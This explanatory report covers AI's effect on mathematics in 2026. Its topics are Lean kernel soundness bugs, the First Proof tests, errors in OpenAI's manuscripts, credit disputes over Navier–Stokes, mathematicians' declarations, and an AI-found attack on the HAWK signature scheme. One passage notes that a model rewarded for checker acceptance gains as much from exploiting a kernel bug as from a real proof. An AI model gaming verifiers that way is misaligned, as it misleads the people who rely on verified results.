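In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that could have let Lean accept a false theorem. Such a bug, called a soundness bug, can make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on 22 July. Lean's release notes (2026) treat it as a limited danger. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to interfere.

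The other bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a gap in how the kernel checked one kind of definition. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers issued a fix an hour later.

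The usual protection against a faulty kernel is to run a second one written by different people, such as nanoda for Lean. The programmer ammkrn compares several checkers to overlapping circles, where the user needs to trust only that no bug lies where they all overlap. This works well against accidents but less well against a proof built to pass, which can use a different bug in each checker. nanoda did not share Lean's bug but had one of its own, and the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both programs accepted the false disproof. nanoda's developers have since fixed their bug, and Lean's developers promise more testing and more independent checkers in their release notes of 28 July 2026. According to the blog, other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too.

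The developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies a reference statement, and comparator tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Jason Rute (2025) had proposed a similar tool on the Lean community's forum. Comparator withstood the bug that Hulin found but not the one behind the Collatz disproof, so a careful user now runs it together with an up-to-date external checker. A person still has to write or read the reference statement.

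What Lean displays on the screen depends on more code than the kernel does. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean's check marks beside a few nonsensical lines presented as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and its first proof, by Andrew Wiles in the 1990s, was very long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a low-level function that handles text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers patched it in the next one.

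An honest author would be unlikely to trigger any of these bugs by accident. AI-generated proofs call for more suspicion because AI developers may train a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its code, so it gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem. Whoever checks the output should therefore use the procedure meant for dishonest authors, even if nobody intended to cheat. AI also helps with repairs, since Hulin and Trail of Bits both used AI models to find their bugs, and their reports allowed the checker's developers to fix them.

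### Proofs that only people have checked

Without a formal check, a specialist's reading is the main protection against an argument that is convincing but wrong. The First Proof project gives some idea of how common such arguments are. In February 2026 its organizers, eleven mathematicians, posted ten problems from their own research and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. When the organizers tried AI models themselves, they received confident proofs of all ten. Only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

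The companies' own systems did better. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and, after hearing from experts, judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company had also believed its proof of the second problem until the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis changed its mind. Staff gave the model some help by suggesting that it retry promising strategies, passing on requests for clarification and, for some problems, picking the best of several attempts.

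Together, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics. That count is uncertain because the first round had no formal grading, and the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. It was also sometimes unclear who had done the work. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between mathematicians and models, although the rules forbade human mathematical input.

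The organizers tightened the procedure for the second batch in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) includes the problems, the human and AI solutions, and the referees' reports. Referees did not know which system had produced an answer. They could grade it as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*. Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

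The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Harvard FAS reports that referees asked for minor revisions to some answers because of inadequate citations, a fault that no proof-checking kernel would detect. Ten problems are too few to establish an error rate, and stronger models have appeared since June.

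Asking another model for a second opinion may help less than one would expect. In a 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician wrote that chatbots' arguments tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the research frontier. Every model she had asked made the same mistake about one technical point in her field. Those models are now old, but newer ones may still share errors, since models that learn from much the same literature can acquire the same false belief.

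### Errors in the October manuscripts

OpenAI presented its October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If that share applies to the 372 groups of results, roughly 215 groups had only written arguments.

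The first errors came to light within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a plus where a minus belongs, invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others used a construction that depended on that argument, and OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes the changes, which ranged from repairing proofs and correcting claims to replacing an outdated citation. Later coverage mentions flaws that invalidated the conclusions of further papers.

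A sign error is the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches. Lean also tracks dependencies between results. If a lemma fails, every theorem that uses it fails too, unless the author leaves a visible placeholder. In written manuscripts, someone has to trace those dependencies by hand. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread through several papers, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

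The three withdrawals and fourteen revisions amount to 2.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts. That figure is a poor estimate of how many contain mistakes, because it counts only what OpenAI and a few readers found in the first days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant and found only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results that still lack a formal proof.

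Some complaints about the manuscripts are not good evidence of an error. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the high-profile results and it described at least one as a serious hallucination, but a chatbot's verdict on a proof is itself unchecked output. Lee also describes a senior colleague who could not follow a paper about one of his favourite problems, but an unreadable paper can still be correct.

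### How far the trust extends

Some people consider mathematics the field where AI output deserves the most trust, and they are probably right about formalized theorems with short, familiar statements. The Riemann hypothesis is the best example. Mathlib contained a formal statement of it, only a few lines long, before Alpöge announced his proof, so nobody had to rely on Claude or Anthropic for the meaning of the claim. A reader can study those lines and the definitions behind them, and leave the 17 million lines of proof to the kernel and other checkers. Nothing comparable exists for an AI-written legal brief or business forecast. This difference meets the checking condition for a distinct question.

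Trust in a machine-checked proof weakens as the statement being proved gets longer. For the Yang–Mills result, trust depends largely on the physicists who compared the code with the problem, much as it would depend on a referee.

The guarantee also covers only the theorem itself. The kernel cannot check whether a result is new or important, or whether an equation describes the object an engineer wants to build. A formal proof that the equations for a bridge have a stable solution would not show that the steel matches the equations.

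Trusting the check is not a reason to trust the model either. The October release credited the same internal system with verified theorems and with three papers that failed because of a sign error. The time between writing a proof and formally checking it may shrink quickly. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, OpenAI's model finished a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. If that becomes routine, fewer sign errors will reach readers, but someone will still have to read the formal statements.

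## Understanding, credit and refereeing when proofs arrive faster than people can read them

Mathematicians still have much to do after they know that a proof is correct. They look for a shorter argument, pick out the steps that carry the main idea, try the method on other problems and teach it to students. In 2026 AI systems began to deliver proofs faster than people could do this work. Disputes over credit followed, along with overloaded journal editors, two public declarations and an advisory group.

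### What mathematicians do with a correct proof

A second proof can be worth having, as a small example shows. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One can prove this by checking that each new odd number leads from one square to the next, since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A proof assistant would accept that, but a student may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Arranging n² dots in a square explains this better, because an L-shaped border along two sides takes 2n + 1 more dots and produces the next square. The picture also raises the question of what happens with cubes.

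In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, uses a story from his childhood to illustrate that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about the age of 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he listed the gaps between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He found that the nth powers always lead to a constant row like this, and that the constant is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later met it in lessons.

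Whole research communities learn in a similar way. In a September 2026 declaration, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints in Romanian, 25 Fields medallists say that the solution of a famous problem used to be a sign that new methods had appeared. Mathematicians would then study those methods through a long process of lectures, discussion and simplification.

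In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that usefulness depends on people coming to understand the mathematics, because without that understanding they cannot work out what they need to know. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later work created by accepting a quick solution now. An unexplained proof leaves a similar debt, since somebody has to find out why it works before anyone can adapt it to another problem.

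### A proof that experts believed but could not learn from

OpenAI's 166-page manuscript presenting its Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest case so far of a proof arriving before people understand it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the manuscript's release, most mathematicians who had spoken publicly thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the main idea connects with other work. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

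Mathematicians had wanted more from this problem than a yes or no answer. Engineers will keep using the equations whatever the answer is. Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, and in time better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Researchers can't get those tools from a proof that nobody can follow, even if the proof contains them.

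Buckmaster and Anthropic's Alpöge also produced such a text when they used AI models to prove blow-up results for related equations in August. Buckmaster called their machine-written proof "the most horrendous" he had seen, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). He meant to rewrite it but published early because of OpenAI's announcement. He considers the published version poorly written too, apart from an introduction that contains the key ideas. One likely cause of the poor writing is that training that rewards only right answers does nothing to improve a model's explanations.

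The evidence of any change since September is indirect. In early December the BBC still described the proof as less well verified by people than the Riemann proof. Bastounis and colleagues were looking for mismatches with the Lean code, not trying to explain the method. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November paper, still unconfirmed at the end of that month, may eventually clarify the mechanism. Acceptance of the manuscript therefore grew much faster than the number of readers who could teach it.

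In most fields, people become confident in a surprising result partly by understanding how someone reached it. With a proof-checking kernel, they can be nearly certain of a theorem that nobody understands, so the readability problem meets the checking condition for a distinct question. The models may ease this problem, since a system that can find a proof may also learn to explain it.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

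Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together privately for about a year, without official backing from either employer. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they obtained blow-ups under a smooth external force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid with buoyancy. A Lean check followed on 22 August.

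The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives each side's account of what happened next. OpenAI says it started on 1 September, after hearing the rumours about two Millennium problems. Buckmaster had heard that news of his progress had reached the company, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician there, who asked for details and offered computing time. OpenAI says its agents had the proof on 5 September, and Buckmaster spoke with its researchers the next day.

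OpenAI concedes that the rumour behind its effort was connected with Alpöge, though it says it realized this only later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rumours had been on the internet. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University reports that he found none from 1 September and dates the first public one to 4 September. The discrepancy bears on how OpenAI heard that a solution might be near, but does not show that the company also heard how the solution worked.

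Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more than it has admitted, though he calls his evidence circumstantial. According to Tom's Hardware, he says OpenAI's proof relied on an outside force, an approach his team had quietly chosen and nobody else he knew was pursuing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two of the four official statements allow an outside force, and a company that assigned agents to every version would have tried this one without a tip.

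The model could also have absorbed an idea from Buckmaster's Codex sessions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen days after the pair got their results. A Guardian editorial recalls that the company could not rule out having improved the model with data from Buckmaster's use of its products. Buckmaster has said that "they" might mean the agents. This possibility has not been established, and OpenAI denies that it used the pair's prompts or proofs.

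Buckmaster separately alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He also says that when he considered going public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes the remark from Buckmaster's public statement. Bubeck's account of the conversations differs, and the only evidence so far of what he said is the two men's word.

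Woit proposes that, as in experimental science, anyone who announces a result found by AI agents should document which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. A reader of his blog objected that a machine-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a person to document an inspiration. Woit replied that reproducibility was not his point, and that mathematicians need to know how these tools work to use them. His proposal is strongest in a dispute over priority, because a Lean proof does not show where its ideas came from, and dated prompts and training records would be the most direct evidence.

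Researchers who fear that a rumour will bring 10,000 AI agents to their problem have a reason to stop talking about unfinished work. Tao has warned of this, according to РБК-Україна, and thinks such secrecy would damage mathematics in the long run. Rival mathematicians could always act on gossip, but they could rarely finish someone else's project within a week.

### The complaints about the August results

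Two of the ten results OpenAI released in August also led to complaints. One concerns how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that this result depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller calls the practice systematic and says it points to research misconduct.

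The missing credit is easier to establish than misconduct, because anyone can compare the two papers, whereas misconduct usually implies that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. A model has no record of which texts it learned an idea from, and it can reproduce an argument without any sign of its origin. That is less of an excuse for the company, whose staff could have searched the literature before publishing.

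The other result concerns groups, structures such as the collection of all rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is sofic, meaning that rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it, and OpenAI's paper gives a group that is not. The key step combines ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers co-authored by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper. But he objected to the announcement, which claimed that there had been no progress on the main result for the ten problems for at least a decade. OpenAI has since corrected the wording.

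Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests that future evaluators of people's work subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation. One difficulty is that a proof that took someone three years may lose most of its merit if a new model appears in the month it is submitted. Root.cz's article on the October release, *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*, mentions someone in a similar position, Jake Boggan, who had worked for 24 years on a conjecture that OpenAI's model reportedly proved.

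As The Guardian points out, artists and office workers make similar complaints about AI companies failing to credit their sources. Mathematics differs mainly in that the borrowing is easier to demonstrate, because an argument has definite steps that experts can trace to an earlier paper.

### More papers than referees

Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told the magazine that AI can be extremely helpful, but the benefit is becoming small beside "the huge mess around it". Many mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before a journal referees them. 24tv.ua's *Искусственный интеллект навсегда изменил математику*, citing Phys.org, reported in August that mathematics submissions there had risen sharply in recent months.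 The rise alone does not show how many of the new papers came from AI systems, but it does give referees more to read, because arXiv does not referee papers itself.

Journals have so far concentrated on disclosure. By June many had guidelines for authors who use AI tools, according to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. In August editors were still deciding how to check AI-written papers and how much detail to require from authors. Referees can use disclosure to decide what to check more carefully, but they still have as much to read.

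If a journal sent each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts to two referees, and each referee spent 20 hours on it, the reviews would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. The 20 hours are an assumption, and many research papers take longer. The model needed about 1,100 hours for the results that succeeded, at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

Lean can take over the part of this work that concerns correctness. The Leiden group therefore asks authors to provide complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also suggests that professional bodies might require formal verification or outside review before submission. Such a rule would protect referees from many false proofs, but it would burden people in areas where nobody has yet formalized the definitions. Referees would still have to judge whether a result is new, interesting and properly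 credited, which were the questions in dispute in the cases of Miller and Thom.

### Two declarations

The Leiden Declaration is dated 2 June, before the arguments over the August results and Navier–Stokes. A working group wrote it over eight months, after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Its central rule is that human authors alone are responsible for a paper's correctness and citations, and that nobody should credit an AI system as an author. The group also wants mathematicians to publish results in peer-reviewed venues, not just in press releases, and wants AI developers to train on mathematicians' work only with consent. It calls for public research laboratories that do not depend on industry for money. Harris (2026) explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that he helped write the declaration partly because company publicity, repeated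 uncritically in the media, misrepresents what mathematics is for.

These rules assume that every paper has a person who can vouch for it. That was reasonable in June, but in September OpenAI released a major result that its own staff could not explain in the way an author normally would. Making authors responsible has little effect if the organization releasing a paper does not want a journal's approval and nobody on its staff depends on academic promotion.

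Twenty-five Fields medallists published a shorter and angrier text on 11 September. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regrets that they had no time to consult others as the Leiden group had done, but thought the situation too urgent to wait. The medallists object to companies using open problems as benchmarks to show how strong a model is. They regard solving problems as only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-produced answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the text by 22 September.

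Tao's signature attracted attention because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* quotes him as saying that the situation had since become much worse. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that another signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared an AI-generated answer to being airlifted to the summit of Mount Everest. The newspaper itself is more sceptical. It says that intellectuals have often feared new tools and have usually been wrong, and it finds it hard to argue that humanity is worse off for knowing more.

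Early-career mathematicians probably have the most to lose. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports Tao's concern that they may lose years of work in the rush. A doctoral student who has spent three years on a problem cannot easily start again if a model solves it in an afternoon. Tao and others want universities to respond by changing how they train and examine students, for instance by making oral defences more demanding.

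### The case against the September declaration

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and shares many of the medallists' worries, but he declined to sign their text, mainly because it treats understanding as the proper goal and problem-solving as a means to it. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he thinks having both has been good for mathematics. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

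This objection is about what mathematicians value, and it does less to answer the complaint about how companies behave. Problem-solvers also suffer, perhaps more than anyone else, if a company takes their problems and publishes unreadable solutions. But Gowers exposes a weakness in the declaration. If a large part of the profession values solutions for their own sake, a company that produces them is not obviously pursuing a goal foreign to mathematics.

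Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), predicting that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed repeatedly, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. He compares older mathematical skills to finding longitude at sea, a once-celebrated problem that satellite receivers now solve for people who know nothing about navigation.

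The comparison with satellite navigation works where people want only the answer, as a ship's captain wants a position or a programmer may want to know that an algorithm is correct. It works less well for Navier–Stokes, where the answer was of little use to engineers without the methods. The classification of finite simple groups is a closer parallel. No individual understood all of it, but each part had at least one person who understood it and could answer questions about it. An AI-generated proof may at first have no such person. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret these proofs together, and he may still be right in the long run, since nothing so far shows that they can't.

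M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding is the goal but thinks the medallists missed the chance to reform their own institutions. Universities and journals have rewarded people for decades for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies' goals diverge from those of mathematics but adds that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with much care either. Both criticisms are compatible with the declaration, because a profession with poor incentives can still have reason to object when wealthy companies exploit them.

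### The advisory group and what OpenAI accepted

On 21 September nine mathematicians and physicists announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Gowers, as well as Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who both signed the medallists' declaration. OpenAI had approached some of the nine about an external board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

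In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that companies may ignore the group or use its words in their publicity. He joined because the declaration he had signed called on companies to address the problem, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one asked how. OpenAI said from the start that the group would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

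AGMAI published its first recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. They draw on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and begin by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that outsiders cannot use. The members fear a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The rest of the document is for companies that continue such testing. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual customs apply, including a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group gives a longer list of duties.

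OpenAI released its October manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* shows how much of the advice it used.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Declined: OpenAI calls it important to continue |
| Deposit papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives |
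| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released Lean code for many proofs and promised more |
| Publish prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Released 10 summaries of reasoning and an average computing figure |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Search the literature and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
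| Pay for work on human understanding, with outside non-profits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The statistics on attempted problems may be the most valuable concession, because without them nobody could have estimated a success rate. There are only 10 summaries of reasoning for 372 groups of results. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, stresses the condition that outside non-profit institutions manage the grants and conferences. In its announcement, OpenAI promises money but does not say who will distribute it. If the company chose which results deserve a workshop, it would influence what mathematicians study next, which AGMAI wanted to prevent.

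OpenAI justifies further testing by saying it wants to give scientists such models and must evaluate them to release them responsibly. This is a good reason to measure a model's ability before release, but a weaker one for using thousands of open problems. First Proof measures research ability without taking away anyone's research topic, because its contributors have already solved the problems. But it uses only ten problems at a time, which gives a coarse measurement, and only open problems can show that a model goes beyond what people have done. Once a model has solved an open problem, keeping the answer secret would also be worse for mathematicians than publishing it. AGMAI itself asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible.

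Reactions to the October release were divided. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose reported 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It described the release of more than 700 files at once as a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had produced the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

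### Harm to a discipline and harm to the public

On 16 September, five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about a different concern, the possible existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see the speed of progress without relying on AI companies' claims, and should therefore speak loudly about it. In this argument, the solved problems are evidence of how fast AI is improving, and the harm would come from what such systems might do outside mathematics.

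Either warning could be justified without the other, but they are easy to confuse because many of the same people give both, and the medallists present their complaint as part of a wider problem that affects all of society. Students could still lose their thesis problems and authors could still go uncredited even if every AI system were harmless, and OpenAI's model would be no safer if the company cited every source and wrote its papers well. Unread papers and missing citations are serious for the people whose work they affect, but they do not in themselves endanger the public.

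The remedies can conflict. AGMAI wants companies to keep advanced problems away from unreleased models, and Alonso reads its statement as a call for fair access to the technology. Someone concerned with public safety may instead want developers to test unreleased models on advanced problems and to restrict access. If a model could find a serious weakness in a widely used cipher, it would be better for its developer to discover this in private testing than for the first customer to discover it. The developer might then have good reason to restrict access, though this would leave most mathematicians without the best tool in their field.

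## Cryptography: the direct route from a theorem to a security failure

A mathematical discovery can break encryption directly, because encryption is secure only while certain calculations take an attacker too long. Anyone who learns a much faster method can write a program that uses it to read messages or forge signatures.

### Why encryption rests on unproved assumptions

Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a minute with a pencil, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes much longer. Computers can multiply numbers with hundreds of digits in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the factors in a practical amount of time. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difference. A bank publishes the large number so that anyone can send it an encrypted message, and keeps secret the factors it needs to decrypt the message.

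Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof would also settle another of the Millennium problems, P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers instead come to trust a problem when enough people have spent enough time failing to solve it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan wrote in a forum discussion, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, that his field designs its systems "with the hope" that breaking them takes at least a certain amount of computing, and that it has misjudged the amount before. He added that some of these problems may have no faster solution, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

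Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sees more room for AI to make progress against public-key systems such as RSA than against symmetric ciphers. In a symmetric cipher, both sides share one secret key, and the cipher mixes the data through many rounds of simple operations. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes such ciphers as deliberately messy and hard to untangle. A public-key system needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. People have found only a handful of mathematical structures with this property, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

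### Flaws in algorithms and bugs in software

A decryption program should reject any message that someone has tampered with. If a programmer forgets to include this check for empty messages, the bug is in the implementation, the software that carries out the algorithm. The algorithm is sound, so the programmer only has to add the missing check and users install an update. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found errors of this kind in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in algorithms.

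A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm affects even programs that implement it correctly. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that a single break defeats every system built on the scheme at once. Hardware, protocols and firmware (the software built into devices) can take years to change. Replacing an algorithm is also slower than patching a bug because two computers can use the new one to communicate only if both support it.

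Replacing a broken cipher doesn't protect data that attackers have already copied. If someone copies an encrypted medical file in 2026 and a fast attack on the cipher appears in 2030, the hospital can't stop them from reading the copy by changing ciphers. A digital signature proves who sent a message and hides nothing, so old signatures reveal no secrets when the signature scheme is broken. However, an attacker can forge new ones, for example on a malicious software update, until everyone stops accepting the scheme.

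### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After 18 months of evaluation, it was one of nine candidates to advance to the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

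HAWK's security depends on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points reached by adding and subtracting a set of fixed steps, called a basis. The same grid has many bases. In two dimensions, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to every point with whole-number coordinates, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). Roughly speaking, HAWK's secret key is a basis, and its public key is a table of products that determines the lengths of the steps and the angles between them. For (2, 1) and (1, 1), the entries are 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. Working back from 5, 3 and 2 to a suitable pair of steps is easy. In HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, the task has 1,024 dimensions, and the scheme is secure only if nobody can do it efficiently.

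Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. A scheme with 64 bits of security takes about 2⁶⁴ operations to break, and each further bit doubles the work. They did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but Claude found one that an attacker can recover from the public key. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the proof and the amount of computation the attack now requires.

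| Version | Estimated attack cost before | Estimated attack cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for attackers | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ logic gates | 2¹⁰⁸ logic gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ logic gates | 2¹⁸² logic gates |

At a billion operations a second, 2⁶⁴ operations take about 585 years and 2³⁸ take under five minutes. The real attack is slower, with an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News. That is roughly 215,000 of the counted operations per core each second, so each "operation" in the estimate involves a good deal of computing. HAWK-512 remains far out of reach, because 2¹⁰⁸ gates would take about 10 quadrillion years even at a billion gates a second.

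Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is accurate for the size of the hardest lattice calculation, which roughly halves, but the bits in the table fall by less, from 150 to 108 for HAWK-512.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took Claude about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several agents worked in parallel. One considered the key idea but rejected it too early, another worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. Matthew Green finds it especially concerning that none of the ingredients were new, since that suggests other schemes may be vulnerable to a thorough search with familiar tools.

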